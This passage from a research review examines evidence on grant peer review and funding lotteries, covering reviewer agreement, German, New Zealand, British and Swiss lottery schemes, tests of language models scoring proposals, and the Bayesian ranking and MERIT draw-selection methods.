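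Danthi and colleagues (2015) similarly compared 165 stimulus grants with 458 regular ones at one institute and found no clear difference in citation impact per million dollars. Wang notes that this does not show that the groups were equal. Park and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that the ranking contains some information across the funding line. It cannot show how well reviewers separate proposals just above the line from those just below it, because the regular group includes proposals with the best scores.

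Gallo and Glisson reviewed 48 studies that compared review decisions with outside measures of quality or success. Among studies that included unfunded applicants, 91% found at least some evidence that reviewers could predict results, compared with 71% of studies that didn't include them. The first figure may overstate reviewers' accuracy, because some of the studies measured applicants' output after the award, when funding may have helped the winners. Both figures also include any positive result, however small.

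Gallo and Glisson conclude that reviewers may be able to separate good projects from poor ones, but not great projects from good ones. They rely partly on Fang and colleagues' analysis, in which the correlation became very small after poorly scored grants were removed. Gallo and Glisson write that it disappeared, but the slope was still 28 times its standard error.

They also examined 227 funded biomedical projects and found that a third published nothing. On a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst, the median score of these projects was 1.9, compared with 1.7 for projects that did publish. The difference is in the right direction but too small to identify in advance which projects would publish nothing.

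### Reviewers disagree about the same proposal

A proposal's score cannot predict much if it depends mainly on who reviewed it. Pier and colleagues (2018) reported low agreement among reviewers who evaluated the same NIH applications. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, similarly studied 2,267 proposals to two UK research councils and found an average correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers' marks for the same proposal.

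Averaging several reviewers helps if their errors are independent. When two reviewers' marks have a correlation of ρ, the standard formula for the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers is

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

At ρ = 0.24, this gives 0.49 for groups of three and 0.76 for groups of ten. Three reviewers are enough for a rough ranking, but a second group of three would often reorder proposals with similar scores. More reviewers would make the ranking more repeatable, though any mistake they all share would remain.

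Reviewers' disagreements can easily change who gets funded. Wang describes work by Graves and colleagues (2011), who repeatedly resampled panel members' scores for 2,705 Australian applications. Of the 620 that won funding, 59% would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers. Only 9% of all applications won every time. In an earlier study by Mayo and colleagues (2006), even the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cut 9% to 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers read it.

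Discussion does not reliably solve the problem. When two panels scored the same 65 proposals, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) found that the panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Pier and colleagues (2017) found that discussion brought the members of a panel closer together but moved different panels further apart, so a funder that sees only one panel may mistake its consensus for accuracy.

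Thelwall and colleagues found better agreement among members of funding panels, with an average correlation of 0.38. These scores were from before the panels met, but the members had already seen the outside reviewers' scores and comments. Some of their agreement may come from this shared information, so the 0.38 is not directly comparable with the 0.24 for reviewers.

### Are these tests valid at all?

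Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that comparing funded grants' scores with their citations is not a valid test of peer review. Both worked at the NIH center that manages most of the agency's reviews, so they had a stake in the answer, but their objections are serious.

They first point out that funded proposals cover only a narrow range of scores. NIH funded 17.4% of the new R01 proposals they examined from 2007 and 2008, and 97% of the winners had scores of 30 or better. Selecting for high scorers in this way shrinks the correlation between scores and later performance. In a classic example, an entrance test for pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the highest scores.

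If scores and results followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.09 among the top fifth of proposals would correspond to about 0.19 among all proposals. This is only a rough guide, since citations are far from a bell curve, but it shows how a study of winners can understate how well reviewers predict results. This matters less for a lottery among good proposals, because the funder has already rejected the weak ones and the lower correlation is the relevant one for ranking the rest.

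Lindner and Nakamura's next objection does apply within the pool. NIH staff chose about 15% of the funded proposals out of order, passing over others with better scores. They also negotiated changes to projects before funding them, but the original scores stayed the same. A poorly scored project may succeed because staff picked it for a good reason or fixed its flaws, which would make reviewers look worse than they are. Smaller budgets and later starts for such projects could have the opposite effect.

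However, staff passed over few of the best-scored proposals. NIH funded about 95% of those in the top 10 percentiles and 86% of those between the 10th and 15th, but only 57% of those between the 15th and 20th. Funding proposals out of score order therefore cannot easily explain the pattern at the very top, though it may distort comparisons near the funding line.

Citations are also a proxy. Lindner and Nakamura argue that authors often cite papers to persuade readers, and that striking but exaggerated findings attract more citations than sound, modest ones. If citations were only a noisy measure of true value, they would understate the reviewers' skill. If citations had a correlation of 0.5 with true value, and their errors were unrelated to the reviewers' errors, a correlation of 0.09 between the reviewers' judgments and citations would imply a correlation of 0.18 between those judgments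 and true value. But reviewers and later authors may both favor fashionable topics, which would make the reviewers look more skillful than they are.

Clavería and colleagues (2000) measured success by expert judgment instead of citation counts, according to New Things Under the Sun's *September 2023 updates* (2023). They had new experts read the proposals, reports and published papers from 2,744 projects that a Spanish health research fund had supported, then mark each project's results from 1 to 10. Projects that specialists had rated "excellent/good" at the proposal stage scored 0.7 points higher than others, after adjustments for differences such as budget and duration. For ratings by reviewers from related fields, the difference was 0.3 points. The average mark was 5.0, so by this measure too, reviewers had a real but small ability to predict a project's success. However, the new experts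 may have shared the original reviewers' tastes.

### What happens to rejected work

Most rejected proposals are never carried out as proposed, so they seldom produce results to measure. Rejected papers are easier to follow, since their authors can publish them elsewhere. Wang studied 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers, so Wang could ask which ones it should have accepted with more places.

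Wang compared ways to fill extra places with rejected papers. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores led to more citations over two years than a lottery with equal chances, at all four numbers of extra places tested. Wang also tested a version of the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest of a panel. When the extra places equaled 10% of the papers accepted that year, choosing papers with one unusually strong supporter did about as well as the lottery. The papers with the best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than those chosen for a lone supporter.

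This is good evidence that the ordinary ranking is still informative below the acceptance line. The same may not hold among equally promising grant proposals. Reviewers of a finished paper can see its results, which reviewers of a proposal have to predict, and Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including poor ones that a funder would have screened out. Wang could also verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers.

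Reviewers can still miss the most important work. New Things Under the Sun reports that Siler, Lee and Bero followed submissions made in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals. Among the rejected papers that had gone through review, better scores were only weakly associated with more citations. The journals rejected all 14 of the submissions that later earned the most citations.

### AI-written proposals and AI reviewers

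The grants Li and Agha studied date from 1980 to 2008, before applicants could ask a language model to improve a draft. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, a 2026 preprint on the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for postdoctoral researchers, argues that such tools are making proposals harder to tell apart. In the latest evaluations, about 5% of proposals fell below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in previous years. The preprint argues that AI separates a proposal's form from its scientific substance, and recommends alternatives such as lotteries.

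The timing does not prove that AI caused the change, and a higher pass rate could partly reflect better proposals. Scores can also bunch together without harming the ranking if their order stays the same. The ranking becomes less reliable when the real differences between proposals shrink and the reviewers' errors do not. This could happen if reviewers used to treat careless writing as a sign of careless planning and AI has removed that clue. The correlation between score and true value would then be lower today than in the older NIH data. A fixed threshold would also screen out fewer proposals, admitting 95 of every 100 to the pool instead of 80.

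Language models could also help review proposals. Thelwall and colleagues tested six models that can run offline, because the proposals were confidential. The best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with slightly different instructions. Its average scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' averages. Given two proposals, it would pick the reviewers' preferred one 57% to 61% of the time.

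The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, slightly below the 0.24 between reviewers. The model had the advantage of averaging ten scores, but it saw only two sections of each proposal. Its correlation with the funding panel's average mark was lower, 0.17. The panel scored only proposals that had passed the first round, so the model, too, had the harder task of ranking proposals that were already good. The models tested were small and medium-sized, and stronger ones might do better.

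*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports a similar test on 142 Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. The language models' scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.22 on average. For the 26 proposals that two expert panels had scored, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62. The models did about as well with only a title and summary as with the full text. Sandström and Thelwall infer that the models were guessing from patterns rather than evaluating the science.

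Both studies measured agreement with reviewers, so neither can show whether a model would predict research results better or worse than people do. Sandström and Thelwall still suggest that AI scores could break ties near the funding line, and Thelwall and colleagues raise the possibility of using them instead of random selection. Under ordinary noise, such a score would beat a coin toss on average if it correlated at all positively with true value among the tied proposals. Neither study tested for that correlation, and agreement with reviewers is little evidence of it, because the reviewers gave those proposals nearly the same score.

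## What happened to projects drawn by lot in Germany and New Zealand?

In Germany, projects chosen by lot were about as likely to lead to publications as projects chosen by a jury. In New Zealand, researchers who won a draw published about as much over the next few years as researchers who lost it. The German comparison measures how much expert choice improves on a draw, while the New Zealand one measures how much a grant adds to a researcher's output. Both studies were too small to rule out sizable differences.

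### How the Volkswagen Foundation chose its projects

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, ran a program called "Experiment!" from 2013 to 2021. It paid up to €120,000 for up to 18 months of work on risky ideas in the natural sciences, life sciences and engineering, and accepted failure as a possible result. The foundation commissioned Röbbecke and Simon to study the program, and they report on it in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (2023). In the first four rounds, a jury chose all 67 winners. From 2017 the foundation nearly doubled the number of grants and awarded about half of them by lot.

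The foundation hoped that a draw would give a chance to unusual projects whose promise reviewers may miss, which Walsweer calls "hidden pearls" in *Give Chance a Chance*. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the program, gave another reason in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Knoke's article on the foundation's website. She said that less experienced jury members may follow senior ones in the final discussion instead of defending their own choices.

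From 2017 the selection had four steps:

1. Applicants sent an anonymous outline of at most three pages, and foundation staff reduced several hundred of these to a shortlist. Knoke puts its size at 80 to 120 proposals. A foundation document from 2019 puts it at 120 to 140.
2. A jury of eight to ten scientists, whom the foundation recruited internationally as generalists, read the shortlist without knowing who had applied. Two members assessed each proposal, and the jury removed those it thought inadequate.
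3. The jury picked the best 15 to 20. Each member also had one "joker", which allowed them to nominate a project on which the jury could not agree.
4. The foundation put all the proposals that had passed into a lottery drum and drew as many again, under the eye of its legal adviser.

Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023), in *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?*, point out that staff rejected more than three-quarters of applications before the jury saw them, and question whether staff could do this consistently. The later draw cannot select a good proposal whose merit staff missed, and the results apply only to proposals that had survived two rounds of screening.

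### When the jury and the drum picked the same project

Accounts conflict on which proposals went into the drum. Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery, could randomised funding* describes a draw from the proposals left after the jury had made its picks. According to Knoke, the jury's picks went into the drum too. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, which summarizes a talk Bischler gave to an international group of funders in 2025, supports Knoke's account. Bischler supervised the program, so her version is more reliable.

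The jury could therefore pick a project that was also drawn from the drum. Mutz and colleagues confirm this but do not explain how the foundation counted such a project. Röbbecke and Simon list 29, 37, 33 and 18 grants for the four rounds with a draw. Three of these totals are odd, which would be impossible if the jury and the draw had each added the same number of different projects. The odd totals would make sense if the foundation funded a project picked both ways only once and did not draw a replacement, although a winner's withdrawal could also produce an odd total.

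The size of the difference an evaluator should expect depends on how the projects are counted. Suppose 60 proposals pass, the jury picks 18, and the foundation draws 18 from the same 60. On average, the draw will include five or six of the jury's picks. Suppose also that 70% of the jury's picks would lead to publications, compared with 60% of the other proposals.

If projects picked by both the jury and the lottery count as part of the lottery group, that group represents the whole pool and has an expected publication rate of 63%, seven percentage points below the jury's picks. If they count only as jury picks, the lottery group consists of projects the jury passed over, and the jury's advantage is ten points. A funder that wants to know what it would lose by replacing the jury's final choice with a draw needs the seven-point figure. The ten-point figure measures how well the jury separated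 its favorites from the rest.

### Equal publication rates, with a wide margin of error

Bischler told Knoke that the study's concluding reports show no difference between the two groups in the number of articles or patent applications. In each group, 60% of projects produced publications. According to DORA's summary of her talk, later funding and careers were also very similar.

The foundation was more cautious in June 2023. In a report on the effects of several of its programs, it said it could not yet tell how the draw had affected quality, because many results were still unpublished (VolkswagenStiftung, 2023). It also said it was difficult to find a measure that gives credit for null results and for learning from failure, both of which "Experiment!" explicitly allowed.

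The groups were small, with about 58 grants each if the foundation evenly split the 117 it awarded in the four rounds with a draw. With a publication rate of 60% in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 18 points in the jury's favor to 18 points in the lottery's. The interval is slightly wider if the foundation left out the last round, whose projects started late.

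That interval easily includes a realistic advantage for the jury. Suppose the jury's judgment within the pool has a correlation of 0.2 with whatever makes a project publishable, and the jury picks the top 30%. If 60% of all projects in the pool would lead to publications, about 69% of the jury's picks would. A comparison of this size would detect that difference only about one time in six. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 450 projects per group, or roughly 30 rounds at the program's pace. If the correlation were 0.09, the figure for citations among the best-scored NIH grants, 64% of the jury's picks would lead to publications, and the comparison would almost always miss the difference.

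The result does suggest that the jury was not very good at predicting whether a project would publish anything. An 18-point advantage would require a correlation of about 0.4 between the jury's judgments and publication, and the actual correlation was probably lower.

Whether a project published anything is also a crude measure of success, because a minor paper counts as much as a breakthrough. Li and Agha found that NIH reviewers added most by spotting exceptional projects, and a jury with the same skill could look no better than a draw on this measure. The draw is meant to find hidden pearls, but if one eligible proposal in 50 is a pearl, a group of 58 will contain about one. That is too few to show whether the draw finds more of them than the jury does.

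### Women and younger researchers

Knoke reports that women won one in six grants before 2017 and one in four afterwards, and that the later figure matched their share of applicants. Women made up the same proportions of the grantees who answered Röbbecke and Simon's survey, with 8 of 48 winners from 2013 to 2016 and 19 of 75 from 2017 to 2019. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about a quarter of the time.

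The draw probably does not account for the whole increase. If women had continued to win one in six of the jury's grants and had won one in four of those drawn by lot, matching their share of applicants, they would have won about 21% of all grants after 2017. That is about 16 of the 75 winners in the survey, three fewer than there actually were. The other three could be due to chance or to a change in the jury's choices. The jury read anonymous proposals both before and after 2017, so it could not have knowingly favored men. Knoke explains the increase by saying that the draw helps early-career researchers, among whom there are more women.

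The age figures changed more. When Röbbecke and Simon's figures for men and women are combined, 14 of the 48 early respondents (29%) were under 40, compared with 37 of the 75 later ones (49%). Chance alone would rarely produce a shift this large. But the early winners answered the survey in 2018, two to five years after their awards, while the later ones answered about a year after theirs. If respondents gave their current age, the early group would look older than it was when it won. The share of postdocs and junior professors rose only from about 42% to 47%, and the share of full professors hardly changed.

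Comparing the jury's picks with the drawn projects from the same rounds would be a better test of the draw's effect on diversity. It would avoid the difference in survey timing and separate the draw's effect from other changes between 2013 and 2019.

### Grantees' views and the critics

Grantees mostly liked the procedure but worried about quality. In Röbbecke and Simon's survey, which 123 of 165 grantees answered, 88% agreed that drawing lots avoids conflicts of interest and unconscious bias, and 85% agreed that it promotes equal opportunity. About three-quarters thought it gives risky research a better chance. However, 70% saw a danger that lotteries would select weaker projects, and 53% thought winning by lot might bring less prestige.

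Knoke gives higher approval figures, such as 92% for equal opportunity, but Mutz and colleagues trace these figures to an earlier survey of only 25 grantees, so the later survey's figures are more reliable. Both surveys left out rejected applicants, who may have liked the procedure less. Röbbecke and Simon say they lacked the resources to include them.

In interviews, grantees stressed that they accepted the draw because experts had reviewed the proposals first. Some regretted receiving no comments from the jury. One professor wanted to find out afterwards whether the jury or the lottery had picked the project, to judge whether it could have won under normal conditions. If most grantees did not know how they had been chosen, that would help the comparison between jury-picked and lottery-picked projects, since neither group could gain or lose confidence from the way it had won.

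At a conference the foundation held in December 2022, several people who study peer review criticized the whole approach. They argued that scientific quality must always be the most important criterion and that there is no alternative to peer review and a deliberate decision, without which funding could become arbitrary. Bischler replied with the figures on publications and patents, which she took as evidence that the foundation had not sacrificed quality for diversity and fairness.

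Her reply reasonably answers the fear that drawn projects would be far worse, but 58 projects per group are too few to support all of it. The critics also had a point, regardless of what the projects produced. A jury can tell a losing applicant why another proposal was better, while a funder that draws lots can only explain why a proposal did or did not qualify. "Experiment!" still used peer review, though. The jury had judged every proposal in the drum worth funding, and it chose about half the winners itself.

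Acceptance may also depend on the funder. Gerhard Fischerauer, a grantee at the University of Bayreuth, said at the same conference that it did not matter to his university whether a grant had come from a draw. Dagmar Simon attributed this to the foundation's high reputation and expected a different response to a lesser-known funder.

### New Zealand's pass-or-fail judgment

New Zealand's Explorer Grants rely more on chance, because experts do not choose any of the winners directly. The grants fund health research that might transform its field, providing up to NZ$150,000 over at most two years (Health Research Council of New Zealand, *2025 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines*, 2024).

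Applicants may not name themselves or their institution in the proposal. Three members of an assessing committee read each proposal and decide, without scoring or ranking, whether it meets three criteria. The research must be potentially transformative, exploratory but viable, and likely to advance the health of Māori, New Zealand's Indigenous people.

A proposal enters the pool at once if all three assessors agree that it meets every criterion. It fails if all three agree that it is not transformative or is unlikely to advance Māori health. When assessors disagree, they can discuss the proposal and judge it again, and a majority on each criterion is then enough. Committee members can also "rescue" a proposal for discussion if it would otherwise drop out. The council puts the pool in random order and offers grants from the top of the list until the money runs out.

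This procedure discards information that the German one keeps, because it gives a proposal that all three assessors admired the same chance of a grant as one that passed every criterion by two votes to one. In return, the funder gets two groups of applicants that differ only by chance and by the grant.

### Winners and losers of the same draw

Adrian Barnett, Philip Clarke and colleagues used these draws for a randomized trial, published in 2024 as *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. HERC, an Oxford health economics center whose researchers worked on it, describes the trial as the first randomized experiment on how medical research funding affects academic productivity.

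| Outcome | Rate among winners divided by rate among losers | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that winners and losers did equally well. The winners published slightly less and received slightly more citations, but both intervals are wide. The true effect of a grant on publications could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third to a rise of 39%. Clarke fairly described the study as a proof of concept and its results as inconclusive, which means the trial did not show that the grants were useless.

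A useful grant might leave little trace in these figures for several reasons. A researcher with several projects may publish many papers unrelated to the grant. Unsuccessful applicants may find money elsewhere and carry out the same project. Under the 2025 rules, the grant pays only for working expenses, not for the named researchers' salaries or student stipends, so it may add little research time. And 3.8 years is a short time to judge research meant to change a field.

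A larger trial could give a clear answer. Judging by the width of the interval for publications, it would need about 700 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase.

### Expert choice and the effect of money

The two programs are easy to treat as two tests of the same idea, but they hold different things constant.

| Comparison | What the groups share | What differs | What it measures |
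|---|---|---|---|
| Jury picks and drawn projects in Germany | Both have grants | How the funder chose them | What expert choice adds to a draw |
| Winners and losers in New Zealand | Both passed the screening | Whether they got a grant | What the money adds |

The New Zealand trial compared winners with losers, and nobody ranked the proposals, so its result is not evidence that reviewers can or can't pick better projects than a lottery. If winners had published twice as much as losers, that would have been a strong argument for research funding, but not for either way of choosing projects.

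Neither program tests the standard itself, because both funded only proposals that met it. Their results could have been the same whether the standard excluded only bad proposals or many good ones too.

The German comparison also measures how much funded projects produce, while a funder needs to know how much its grants add. Suppose researcher A would publish ten papers with a grant and nine without it, while researcher B would publish six with it and two without. A jury that correctly predicts output will pick A, and a comparison of funded projects will make that choice look right. But the grant adds one paper if it goes to A and four if it goes to B. A funder that wants to increase total research output should therefore fund the proposals where its money adds the most, which may not be the ones with the highest expected output.

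To find out whether experts can do this, a funder would need to measure the effect of a grant separately for proposals that experts rated highly and for other eligible ones. New Zealand cannot do so because its assessors don't give ratings. In Germany, every jury pick got a grant, so there are no unfunded picks to compare them with. A funder could record reviewers' scores, draw the winners regardless of score, and then compare winners with losers at each score level.

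Mutz and colleagues proposed a partial solution for "Experiment!", a study that would follow both funded and unfunded applicants, measure their output at four points in time, and compare the effects of jury decisions with those of the draw. It would include the many eligible proposals that were not drawn, which Röbbecke and Simon's survey of grantees left out. But Mutz and colleagues conceded that 30 to 40 grants a year were probably too few for reliable statistics.

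### The British Academy's larger trial

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, is running a trial with far more applicants. Since 2022 it has drawn lots to award its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000 and last up to two years. Fellows of the academy first assess the applications, and those that meet a quality threshold enter the draw.

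The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that, in the first three years of the trial, the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%. The gap stayed at two percentage points, so most of the increase in awards seems to come from a change in who applied. For Black and Black British researchers, the share of awards rose from 2% to 3% and the share of applications from 3% to 4%.

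Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) support this reading in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*. They compared applicants for the academy's small grants with applicants for two of its fellowships, before and after the change, to separate the effect of the lottery from wider trends. About 500 more people a year applied for the small grants, and the rise was especially large among Asian and British Asian researchers. So a lottery may diversify a funder's grants by encouraging different people to apply, even if reviewers were not biased before. One of the three, Ken Emond, works for the academy.

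Other publications from 2025 add little on the quality of research. Dagmar Simon's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* (2025), which has the same title as Knoke's article, presents selected findings from the existing study of "Experiment!". In *Sceptics and champions*, Davies and Ingram (2025) examined what participants thought of a partly random scheme for projects to improve research culture.

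The British Academy's trial could eventually show the effect of funding much more clearly than New Zealand's did. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications. About 60% of applicants passed the threshold in earlier rounds, and at that rate a single round would put more than 700 people in the draw. But the grants are much smaller than New Zealand's, so their effect on a researcher's total output may be smaller and harder to detect. If losers can enter again, some will win later, which would also narrow the difference between winners and losers.

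Barnett and Clarke are working with the academy on the analysis. The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to collect results from two-year grants.

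## Which options should enter the draw, and with what odds?

A draw should include the options that the selector cannot confidently rank against each other, so the number of options should depend on how uncertain their scores are. Even when scores are uncertain, the selector can maximize the expected score by picking a single option. A draw is therefore justified only by another aim, such as protecting against the worst case or limiting how much one reviewer can decide, and the best odds depend on that aim.

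### The Swiss draw near the funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only among a few proposals near the funding line. According to Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate*, the foundation tried this between 2018 and 2020 in Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship scheme for junior researchers who want to work abroad. It then made the lottery available as a last resort in all its schemes, starting in 2021 according to SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*.

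Marco Bieri, a scientific officer at the foundation, told Trentacosti (2021, *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*) that panels sometimes had to choose between proposals near the cutoff that they found virtually impossible to tell apart. He saw a danger that panels would fall back on irrelevant criteria or unconscious bias.

In the fellowship scheme, two panel members assess each proposal. The clearly outstanding and clearly uncompetitive proposals skip the panel discussion, and the panel ranks the rest. A separate committee then sets the funding line and decides whether to draw lots. Staff put numbered slips into opaque capsules, draw the capsules from a transparent bowl and film the process. Decision letters tell applicants whether a draw decided their application.

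Bieri said that random selection applied to "very few proposals" but gave no count. Applicants mostly accepted it, though there was some concern that it might harm the foundation's reputation. Neither Bieri nor the foundation, in its description of the procedure, reports how the drawn projects turned out. The Swiss scheme is therefore useful mainly as a worked-out method for deciding who enters a draw.

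### How votes determine the pool

Heyard, Ott and colleagues developed that method, which they call Bayesian ranking, in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021). Several of them worked for the foundation. The method has four steps.

1. A statistical model treats each vote as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the reviewer's habit of marking high or low, and noise. The correction for habit matters when someone cannot vote because of a conflict of interest. Suppose nine panel members give two proposals a 6 each, and a strict tenth member, who gives everything a 4, may vote on only one of them. The plain averages are 5.8 and 6.0, although the panel thinks equally well of both.
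2. The model produces a range of plausible qualities for each proposal. A computer draws thousands of sets of these values, and each set gives one possible ranking. A proposal's average place across all of them is its expected rank. This equals one plus the sum, over all the other proposals, of the probability that each is better.
3. The computer finds a 50% credible interval for each proposal's rank, which covers the middle half of its simulated places.
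4. The expected rank of the last proposal that the budget can cover becomes the provisional funding line. The foundation funds proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. Proposals whose interval contains the line enter an even draw for the remaining money.

Suppose five proposals compete for two grants, and the simulated rankings come out as follows.

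| Proposal | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Expected rank | 50% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1 to 1 | Funded |
| B | 0% | 47% | 43% | 10% | 0% | 2.63 | 2 to 3 | Draw |
| C | 0% | 43% | 47% | 10% | 0% | 2.67 | 2 to 3 | Draw |
| D | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 3.70 | 4 to 4 | Rejected |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 | 5 to 5 | Rejected |

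B has the second-best expected rank, 2.63, which sets the funding line. The intervals for B and C both contain the line, so a lottery between them decides the second grant. D comes second in one ranking out of ten, but it is left out of the draw because its interval is entirely below the line.

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to the fellowship round of February 2020, in which five panels received 181 proposals. The panels discussed 79 proposals and could fund 32 of them. The method identified a draw group in only two panels, medicine and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), with four proposals competing for two grants in each. A draw would therefore have decided four of the 32 grants. In the other three panels, the intervals left no doubt about which proposals belonged above the funding line. These are simulated recommendations, so they don't show how often the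 foundation actually held a draw.

Heyard, Ott and colleagues report in *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias in the Ranking of Peer-Reviewed Grant* that SNSF's Research Council decided to adopt the method in most of its schemes in 2022. According to a factsheet SNSF gives its panel members, the ranking now defines the draw groups, and the foundation draws lots only when it cannot fund the whole group.

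Heyard and colleagues also tested the ranking on 500 simulated competitions, each with 50 proposals and ten reviewers. The mean squared error of the estimated ranks was 3.7, compared with 4.3 for plain averages. This is a small improvement, from a typical error of about 2.1 places to about 1.9. The simulations compared only rankings and did not test the lottery.

### What a wider pool costs

Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval "a political choice", made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. No statistical rule requires that width. With a 90% interval, the ranges for B, C and D in the example would all run from second to fourth place, and D would join the draw.

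The next table shows how widening the pool reduces the number of the two best proposals that the funder can expect to fund. The last row assumes that every proposal except E meets a minimum standard and that the funder awards both grants by a draw with equal odds.

| Rule | Proposals in the draw | Expected number of the best two funded |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A and B | None | 1.47 |
| Swiss rule, 50% interval | B and C | 1.45 |
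| Swiss rule, 90% interval | B, C and D | 1.33 |
| Even draw above a standard | A, B, C and D | 1.00 |

Drawing between B and C loses almost nothing because they are almost equally likely to be second best. Most of the loss comes from including proposals the funder could already tell apart. In the even draw, A misses out half the time, and D has a one in three chance of getting a grant while A does not, even though A ranked above D in every simulation.

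Goldberg and colleagues object to draws with equal odds above a threshold for this reason. The objection is weaker for New Zealand's Explorer Grants, where assessors give no scores and nobody knows which eligible proposals are stronger. But a funder that has already collected detailed scores needs a good reason to ignore them.

The Swiss intervals may also be too narrow, because they describe uncertainty about the panel's opinion rather than about true value. Agreement between individual members of the medicine panel was only 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the panel had 17 members, and by the standard formula for averaging independent reviewers, the averages of two such panels would correlate at about 0.93. A large panel's average opinion can therefore be measured precisely even if it predicts poorly what the research will achieve.

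Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with true value among the eligible proposals, and both follow bell curves. A proposal that scores two standard deviations above another has the higher true value only about 61% of the time. A funder that wanted to draw lots whenever it was less than 75% sure which of two proposals was better would have to enter nearly all the eligible proposals. Heyard and colleagues accept that their method covers only the uncertainty a funder can observe and quantify.

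A funder could reasonably respond by widening the pool, since each additional entrant lowers the expected quality of the selection only slightly when the correlation is weak. The funder still has to explain what benefit the draw provides.

### Ranges without probabilities

Proposition 2.1 implies that a funder that trusts a probability model like the Swiss one needs no lottery to choose the best projects. MERIT, Goldberg and colleagues' algorithm, is for funders that have only a range of plausible quality for each proposal, with no view on which values are more likely. The range might run from the lowest reviewer score to the highest, or cover the scores a proposal gets under several defensible ways of weighting the criteria.

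MERIT uses only the order of these ranges. If A's whole range is above B's, then A is better. If the ranges overlap, either could be better. Every ranking that fits these comparisons counts as possible, and MERIT chooses the odds pᵢ, which add up to the number of grants k, to achieve

max over p of [ min over σ of Σᵢ pᵢ × 1(σ(i) ≤ k) ]

Here σ is a possible ranking, and 1(σ(i) ≤ k) equals one if proposal i is among the k best and zero otherwise. The sum is the expected number of the k best proposals that win grants. The minimum makes this a game against an opponent who sees the odds and then picks the least favorable ranking, but cannot foresee the draw.

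In the five-proposal example, suppose A's range is above all the others, E's is below them, and the ranges for B, C and D overlap. Funding A and B guarantees only one of the best two proposals, because C or D might be second best. Funding A and one of B, C and D, drawn with equal odds, guarantees an average of 1.33 of the best two.

Goldberg and colleagues also require that no draw fund a proposal while rejecting one whose interval lies entirely above the funded proposal's. After finding the odds, their algorithm shifts probability from the weaker proposal to the stronger in each such pair until the stronger is certain of a grant or the weaker has no chance of one. These shifts never reduce the worst-case result. The Swiss rule also meets the requirement, since every interval in its draw contains the funding line and so overlaps the others.

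The main practical difficulty is that the number of possible sets of winners grows very rapidly with the number of grants. MERIT gets around this by starting with a few constraints and repeatedly adding those that its current solution violates. It handled more than 10,000 proposals on a laptop in under five minutes.

### Where MERIT wins and where it ties

Goldberg and colleagues compared MERIT with the Swiss rule on reviews from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, forming the ranges in several ways. In the worst case, MERIT selected a larger share of the best proposals, by up to 19 percentage points. This is partly because the test measured exactly what MERIT maximizes.

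In Goldberg and colleagues' simulation of strict and lenient reviewers, MERIT only tied with the Swiss rule, and a corrected ranking did about as well as the lotteries. The tie is mildly encouraging because MERIT's extra protection did not visibly lower average results, but it gives a funder that cares only about average results no reason to switch from the Swiss rule.

The choice between the two lotteries made little difference to the Swiss project grants of April 2020, which had 353 proposals and money for 106. Goldberg and colleagues' percentages work out to 99 certain grants under the Swiss rule, with the other seven drawn from 13 proposals. Under MERIT, 100 grants were certain and the other six were drawn from 12 proposals.

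How the funder formed the ranges mattered much more. Fewer than 9% of the possible votes were missing. Goldberg and colleagues formed each proposal's range by calculating its median vote twice, first with the missing votes set to the lowest possible score and then with them set to the highest. With these ranges, about 95 proposals entered the draw in both lotteries, and only 19 were certain of a grant. A funder that wants the size of its pool to reflect uncertainty therefore has to decide first which kinds of uncertainty the ranges should include.

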